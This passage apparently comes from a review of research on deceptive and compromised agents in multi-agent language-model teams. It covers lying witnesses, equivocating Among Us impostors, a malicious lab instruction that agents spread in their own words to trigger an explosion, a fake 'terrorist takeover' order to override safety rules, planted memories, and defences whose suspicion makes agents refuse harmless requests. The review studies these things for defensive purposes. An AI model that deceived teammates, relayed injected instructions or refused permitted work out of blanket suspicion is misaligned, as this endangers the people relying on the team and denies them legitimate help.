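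Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. Llama loses little payoff by doing so when no other player can profit from it. For example, payoff gaps in mixed groups were small in a coordination game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

### When the hidden fact is about the world

In the Stag Hunt, a false promise comes with a harmful action. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a liar can do harm only through its messages. Five agents must work out where an object ended up after a series of moves. Each sees only some of the moves, and exactly two see the object reach its final location. Their combined observations are enough to identify that location.

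The researchers ran 120 stories with each of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. In half of the runs, one of the two final witnesses lied, in some stories by claiming that the object had later moved back to its previous location. After three rounds of discussion, the researchers counted the other four agents' votes.

With honest witnesses, at least three of the four agents chose the right location in 72.5% of runs. With one liar, they did so in 14.2% of runs. A majority chose the false location in roughly 43% of the runs with a liar, and the other failures ended without an agreed location. Grok 4.5 did best with honest witnesses and worst with a liar.

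Before the agents exchanged messages, no group had a majority for the right location, and more than three-quarters of the votes were "unknown". Messages therefore led to more right answers even when one agent lied, but they also led many groups to agree on a wrong answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the reward for a right one, a team with a liar does better to stay silent and answer "unknown".

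Another test, run only with GPT-5.5, shows that the false message itself caused most of the harm. When one final witness gave no testimony and left before the discussion, the other agents still reached a correct majority in 93 of 120 stories, so they usually didn't need its report. When the witness made one false statement and then left, they reached a correct majority in only 37. Honest agents kept the false claim in the discussion after the witness left. In the last round, 273 of them referred to it, and 197 of those endorsed the false location.

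In the main runs with a liar, the three agents other than the final witnesses mentioned the two witnesses' testimony about equally often, so they had not overlooked the true report. But 71% of their statements endorsed the liar's location, while 25% endorsed the honest witness's.

This may be less of a reasoning failure than it seems. A witness that saw the object arrive can't rule out a later move unless it kept watching, so a claim that the object moved again can fit everything the honest agents report. An agent that assumes all its teammates are honest can sensibly use the latest reported move to locate the object.

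Language-model teams can also fail to combine what they know even when no agent lies. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which each agent has a private clue and some shared information. Across 15 models, groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them to find the right one. A lie can therefore harm a team whose return without lies is already well below what its information would allow.

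### Misleading without saying anything false

A message can also mislead without containing a false statement. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* with four to eight agents, all using Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates with tasks to complete, and the others are impostors who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject.

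Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive statements into types. About 91% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads without being strictly false. For example, an impostor might say that it was near a room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2% were falsehoods and 0.7% left out relevant facts, while Gemini couldn't classify the rest. Gemini's labels matched human labels for 86% of a sample of 50 statements. These percentages are shares of the deceptive statements, so they don't show how often impostors tried to deceive.

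Cross-checking is poorly suited to this kind of deception because a vague answer may contain no claim to compare with other reports. But there is little evidence that the vagueness helped impostors, since no type of deception significantly predicted who won. Games with more ejections had more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion, but those games also tend to have more meetings and therefore more statements of every kind.

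The number and length of the crew's discussions had little measurable effect on the result either, though crews that ejected more players were more likely to win. If the agents' votes depended little on what others said, even a skilful lie would have had little effect on them. One could test this by replacing an impostor's statement with a different one and seeing whether the votes changed.

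## What do defences for language-model agents cost in cooperation?

An agent that distrusts its teammates' messages is harder to mislead, but it may also refuse honest requests. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured both effects in the same language models.

The researchers simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. Atlas manages the project, Deng runs the laboratory robot, and work starts when Atlas receives an instruction to improve the laboratory's crystals. After the agents have processed two messages, an attacker sends a malicious instruction to one of the other five agents, aiming to make the robot carry out a reaction that blows up the laboratory. The researchers wanted to see whether the instruction would spread, so they never sent it directly to Deng, who would probably have obeyed it without passing it on.

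The agents did spread the attacker's message, mostly in their own words. In one run, Faraday told Curie about an urgent customer order, Curie told Atlas that it was redirecting all resources to the order, and Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot. By then the message looked like a normal instruction from the manager, so a filter that searched for the attacker's original text would have missed it.

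The researchers compared four defences. A passive instruction told every agent to beware of suspicious messages, and an active one also told it to stop them from spreading. The other two, which they call vaccines, placed a false memory at the start of each agent's history. The passive vaccine was a memory of refusing a malicious request, and the active one also included warning teammates. The memories described attacks unrelated to the one being tested, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address, so that an agent could not recognise the attack from memory.

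### What suspicion costs

In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of runs that ended without an explosion, out of 36 for each model and defence. The second comes from a separate test of cooperation, in which the researchers took 30 agents partway through ordinary runs, gave each six unusual but harmless instructions, and counted how often they complied.

| Model (all from 2024) | No defence | Passive instruction | Active instruction | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
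|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January | 86.1 / 91.7 | 72.2 / 80.0 | 66.7 / 87.8 | 94.4 / 97.2 | 80.6 / 95.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April | 86.1 / 64.4 | 100 / 29.4 | 100 / 42.8 | 94.4 / 63.9 | 91.7 / 62.8 |
| GPT-4o, May | 80.6 / 97.8 | 94.4 / 68.3 | 91.7 / 74.4 | 77.8 / 96.7 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, July | 50.0 / 92.2 | 69.4 / 63.9 | 80.6 / 77.8 | 50.0 / 91.1 | 86.1 / 90.6 |
| GPT-4o, August | 80.6 / 91.7 | 100 / 26.1 | 100 / 16.7 | 100 / 91.7 | 94.4 / 92.2 |
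| Published average | 76.7 / 87.1 | 87.2 / 52.3 | 87.8 / 60.7 | 83.3 / 87.5 | 90.0 / 87.6 |

The published averages for cooperation differ slightly from the averages of the five rows, perhaps because they include a sixth model that appears in the paper's method section but not in its tables.

On average, the instructions raised resistance by about 11 points and lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. The vaccines left cooperation unchanged, and the active one raised resistance by 13 points. The contrast was clearest in the August version of GPT-4o, which prevented every explosion with either the active instruction or the passive vaccine, but accepted 17% of harmless requests with the instruction and 92% with the vaccine. The loss of cooperation therefore depends heavily on how the designer makes an agent suspicious. This may be because a general warning makes everything unusual look suspect,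 while a remembered example shows the agent what kind of request to refuse.

Active vaccines averaged 90.0% resistance and active instructions 87.8%, a gap smaller than the statistical error, so we can't tell from these figures which defence gives the most resistance. The case for vaccines depends on their effect on cooperation. The passive vaccine, however, did nothing for GPT-4o mini.

The test of cooperation probably exaggerates the loss of cooperation in everyday work, because it used only requests that a suspicious agent is likely to refuse. If 1% of a team's requests are unusual and agents handle the rest as before, the passive instruction lowers overall compliance by about a third of a percentage point. But the unusual 1% could include the emergencies. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is only a stand-in for how well a team works together. They did not measure how much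 each defence slowed the work on the crystals, so their results don't allow a clean comparison between a defence's benefit and the work lost. The models are also more than two years old, and the attacks were simple by the standards of the time.

In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) define the cost more directly, as the drop in the share of harmless tasks a team completes once it has the defence. They compared four defences against misuse, compromised agents and collusion. On coding tasks, an automated monitor and a guardian agent that remembers earlier actions each cut a compromised agent's success by 60 points. Neither measurably protected against colluding agents, perhaps because each agent's actions can look harmless on their own. None of the four defences worked against every threat. The attackers used fixed templates, so the reduction may be smaller than 60 points against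 an attacker that adapts.

### Whose confidence should count?

An agent can also weigh its teammates' answers instead of treating all unusual messages with suspicion. In one method, CP-WBFT, each sender reports how confident it is, and the most confident answers count for more. This works only if senders report their confidence honestly, because a liar can claim to be certain.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). Each agent answers the question, scores its own answer from 0 to 1 and sends the answer to its neighbours. It then scores every answer it receives and discards up to F of those that score below its own, starting with the lowest. Finally, it reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. Suppose F is 3, an agent gives its own answer 0.6, and its neighbours' answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and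 0.2. The agent discards the three lowest-scoring answers and keeps the one that scored 0.5, even though that is below its own score, because it has reached the limit of three.

The tests of both methods used networks of seven agents over six rounds. In most tests, four agents ran a strong model, two ran a weaker one, and one liar sent stored answers from a weak model with a claimed confidence of 1. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the exchange in networks where every agent could message every other.

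| Questions and strong model | Self-reported confidence: weak agents | Self-reported confidence: strong agents | SAC: weak agents | SAC: strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 maths problems, GPT-4o mini | 23 → 49 | 81 → 50 | 26 → 34 | 81 → 78 |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 72 → 17 | 85 → 17 | 77 → 80 | 83 → 82 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 44 → 47 | 68 → 47 | 42 → 55 | 68 → 72 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62 → 0 | 78 → 0 | 67 → 72 | 74 → 67 |
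| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol, three liars | – | 100 → 10 | – | 100 → 93 |

The agents' accuracy before they exchange messages serves as a no-communication baseline. With self-reported confidence, one liar lowered the strong agents' accuracy far below this baseline. With SAC, their accuracy ranged from 10 points below the baseline to 4 points above it across all the tests and network layouts, so they mostly kept their solo accuracy but gained little from their teammates. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every HMMT question correctly by itself, so messages could only lower its accuracy, and it would have done better to ignore them.

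Weak agents get most of the benefit of SAC, but their gains are limited. In the first test they gained only 8 points, though copying a strong agent would have gained them more than 50. They did better with self-reported confidence, despite the liar, because that method pulled all the agents towards the same answers. A weak agent often can't tell which of its teammates is right, and Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident weak agent may give correct answers low scores and discard them.

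They also prove that the answers an agent keeps score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, provided that the network has enough links and no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours. The proof assumes that the agent keeping the answers is itself reliable. A weak agent that scores its own answer 0.3 discards only answers that score below 0.3, so it can keep a false answer scored 0.4 even if every reliable answer scored 0.8. The guarantee also covers only scores, and a persuasive false answer may score well. A certified vote over messages doesn't depend on the receiver's judgement in this way.

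SAC needs 13 model calls per agent over six rounds, or 91 for a team of seven, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once. Some of SAC's gains may come from the extra reasoning, since an agent that reconsidered its own answer six times might also improve. Every network in the main experiments included at least one liar, so the results don't show how much SAC would reduce cooperation in a fully honest team.

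### Learning whom to contact

SAC judges each answer separately and keeps no record of which agents sent bad ones. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that keeps such a record for networks of agents with different owners. When an agent lacks something it needs, it looks for peers that seem relevant and trustworthy and asks a few of them. A safety check examines what the sender releases and what the receiver accepts. Each agent then records in a signed log how useful the reply was, and later searches use these records to rank peers and exclude bad ones.

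Wang and colleagues tested AEP on coding tasks in a network with 16 honest agents. Malicious agents acted normally until another agent contacted them, then returned corrupted but harmless-looking content. The researchers compared AEP with A2A, in which agents send requests to peers they already know, and with a version that broadcasts each request to all known peers. They also tested both baselines with Qwen3Guard, a model that screens for unsafe text. The table shows the normalised drop in task score compared with a clean run (0 means no loss) and the rate of contact with malicious agents early and late in the run.

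| Protocol | Drop, 10% malicious | Drop, 40% malicious | Malicious contact rate, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 0.017 | 1.000 | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| A2A with filter | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.333 → 0.333 |
| Broadcast | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.400 → 0.400 |
| Broadcast with filter | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.400 → 0.400 |
| AEP | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.500 → 0.000 |

AEP started with the highest contact rate but stopped contacting malicious agents by the end. This protects strongly against an agent that corrupts everything it sends. The test did not include an agent that builds a good record before it lies, as the human deceivers in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did.

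Protection did not seem to worsen performance on ordinary work. In a network of the same size, AEP scored 99.2 out of 100 on coding tasks, compared with 82.7 for broadcasting and 67.0 for A2A. It used about 10,100 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per task, compared with 11,700 for broadcasting and 5,800 for A2A. With 64 honest agents, it used about four times as many tokens as A2A, but fewer than broadcasting. Over a longer series of 36 coding tasks, it scored 98.0 and used only a quarter more tokens than A2A.

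But these comparisons don't isolate the defence's effect on cooperation, because AEP is also better at finding useful peers. In a test of AEP's components, removing its routing lowered the task score from 97.4 to 27.8. Isolating the defence's effect would require comparing the task scores of honest teams with and without the safety check. For that comparison, Wang and colleagues report only privacy leaks and successful injections.

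The evidence is also limited. Each run in the main tests had only six tasks, so one failure changes the completion rate by about 17 percentage points. Such small samples may explain why adding the filter to A2A appeared to increase the damage when 10% of agents were malicious. AEP's developers ran all of these tests, and an independent test with more tasks could give quite different margins.

### Does the team's structure protect it?

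A designer can also limit the damage by choosing who reports to whom. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared three team structures in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next; in a flat team, all the agents talk to each other; and in a hierarchical team, a higher-level agent oversees others that can also talk among themselves. The researchers made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its role so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

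In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. Honest teams beat a single agent by only about 5 points, so a linear team with one faulty member probably does worse than one agent working alone. Faulty agents lowered scores by 22.6 points in writing code but only 4.7 in translation.

Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchies do well because the agent at the top sees several versions of the same answer. They also tried two defences, one that lets every agent challenge the messages it receives and another that adds an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems.

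Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite ranking in *When Messages Go Wrong*, which studied messages that were lost, delayed or damaged rather than deceptive. Flat teams completed 53.0% of tasks despite these faults, while sequential teams completed 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%. Almost all of the flat teams' advantage came from the step where an agent hands its evidence to the agent that checks or decides. When that message went missing, the flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', but the structures differed by less than a point when faults hit earlier steps.

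The two studies are consistent if a second route for the evidence is what protects a team. Huang and colleagues' hierarchies had a second route because several agents gave the top agent their own answers, while in Zhou and colleagues' tests the flat teams had one. A structure's name is therefore a poor guide to its resilience. Routes also mattered more than the model, since changing to a flat structure rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs and changing the model rescued less than 5%. A second route doesn't help if the same fault or deceptive agent can affect both routes.

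A damaged message can also be as hard to notice as a lie. About 21% of the recorded failures gave no immediate sign of a problem. The share rose to 76% when only part of a message was missing, since the receiver got something that looked complete and carried on.

A team's structure also affects whether it carries out harmful tasks. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared a chain with a star, where a central agent deals with the others, and a mesh, where all agents are connected. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that teams completed in each arrangement.

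| Benchmark | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web browsing) | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| OS-Harm (computer use) | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| RedCode-Gen (coding) | – | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |

The mesh was the safest choice for web browsing, but it completed only 81% of the harmless tasks there, compared with 95% to 98% for the star and the chain. It was not the safest on the other two benchmarks, so a designer who chose it for safety might sacrifice task completion without getting the expected protection.

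### False facts and smuggled instructions

False facts and smuggled instructions need different defences. A false fact, such as "the customer has returned the item", misleads an agent about the world, while a smuggled instruction, such as "issue the refund and tell the others to do the same", is meant to control what the agent does and may contain nothing false.

Evidence, such as a second report or the sender's record, protects an agent against false claims. But it doesn't settle whether the agent should obey an instruction, because every honest teammate may agree that someone gave the order. Limits on what a message may command protect against smuggled instructions. In the laboratory, the software could block the robot from combining certain chemicals without a person's approval, whoever asked and whatever emergency they described.

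Such limits do little against false facts. An agent that wrongly believes the item has come back can issue the refund within its normal powers. The dual-LLM pattern, one of the defences in ORBIT, has the same weakness. One model reads untrusted messages but can't use tools, while another uses tools but never sees the messages themselves. This keeps an order hidden in a message from reaching the model that could carry it out, but a false account balance still gets through.

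Removing AEP's safety check raised the success rate of malicious injections from 0% to 100%. But screening for unsafe text only partly protected A2A and broadcasting against corrupted content, because a wrong fact may not look unsafe. AEP avoided most of the damage from corrupted content by learning which peers to stop asking.

Many attacks combine the two. One of the laboratory messages claimed that terrorists had taken over the facility, then ordered the agents to override their safety rules. SAC could face a similar attack. The receiver's model has to read an answer to score it, so a liar could attach an instruction to give the answer full marks. The liars in Lee and colleagues' tests did not try this.

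Instructions can also outlast the message that carried them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that an attack is much harder to undo once it reaches memory shared by several agents than it is in a single agent. The vaccines also work through memory. If a planted memory of refusing an attack can change an agent's behaviour, a planted memory of obeying one might too, so a team that relies on vaccines has to control who can write to its agents' memories.

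*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" as a general term for the cooperation that teams lose to stronger controls, and lists secure coordination without that loss as an open problem. Limits on specific actions should reduce cooperation less than general suspicion does, because an agent can safely accept an odd request if its permissions rule out serious harm. These limits still delay work when an honest teammate has a good reason to ask for something forbidden and must wait for a person to approve it.
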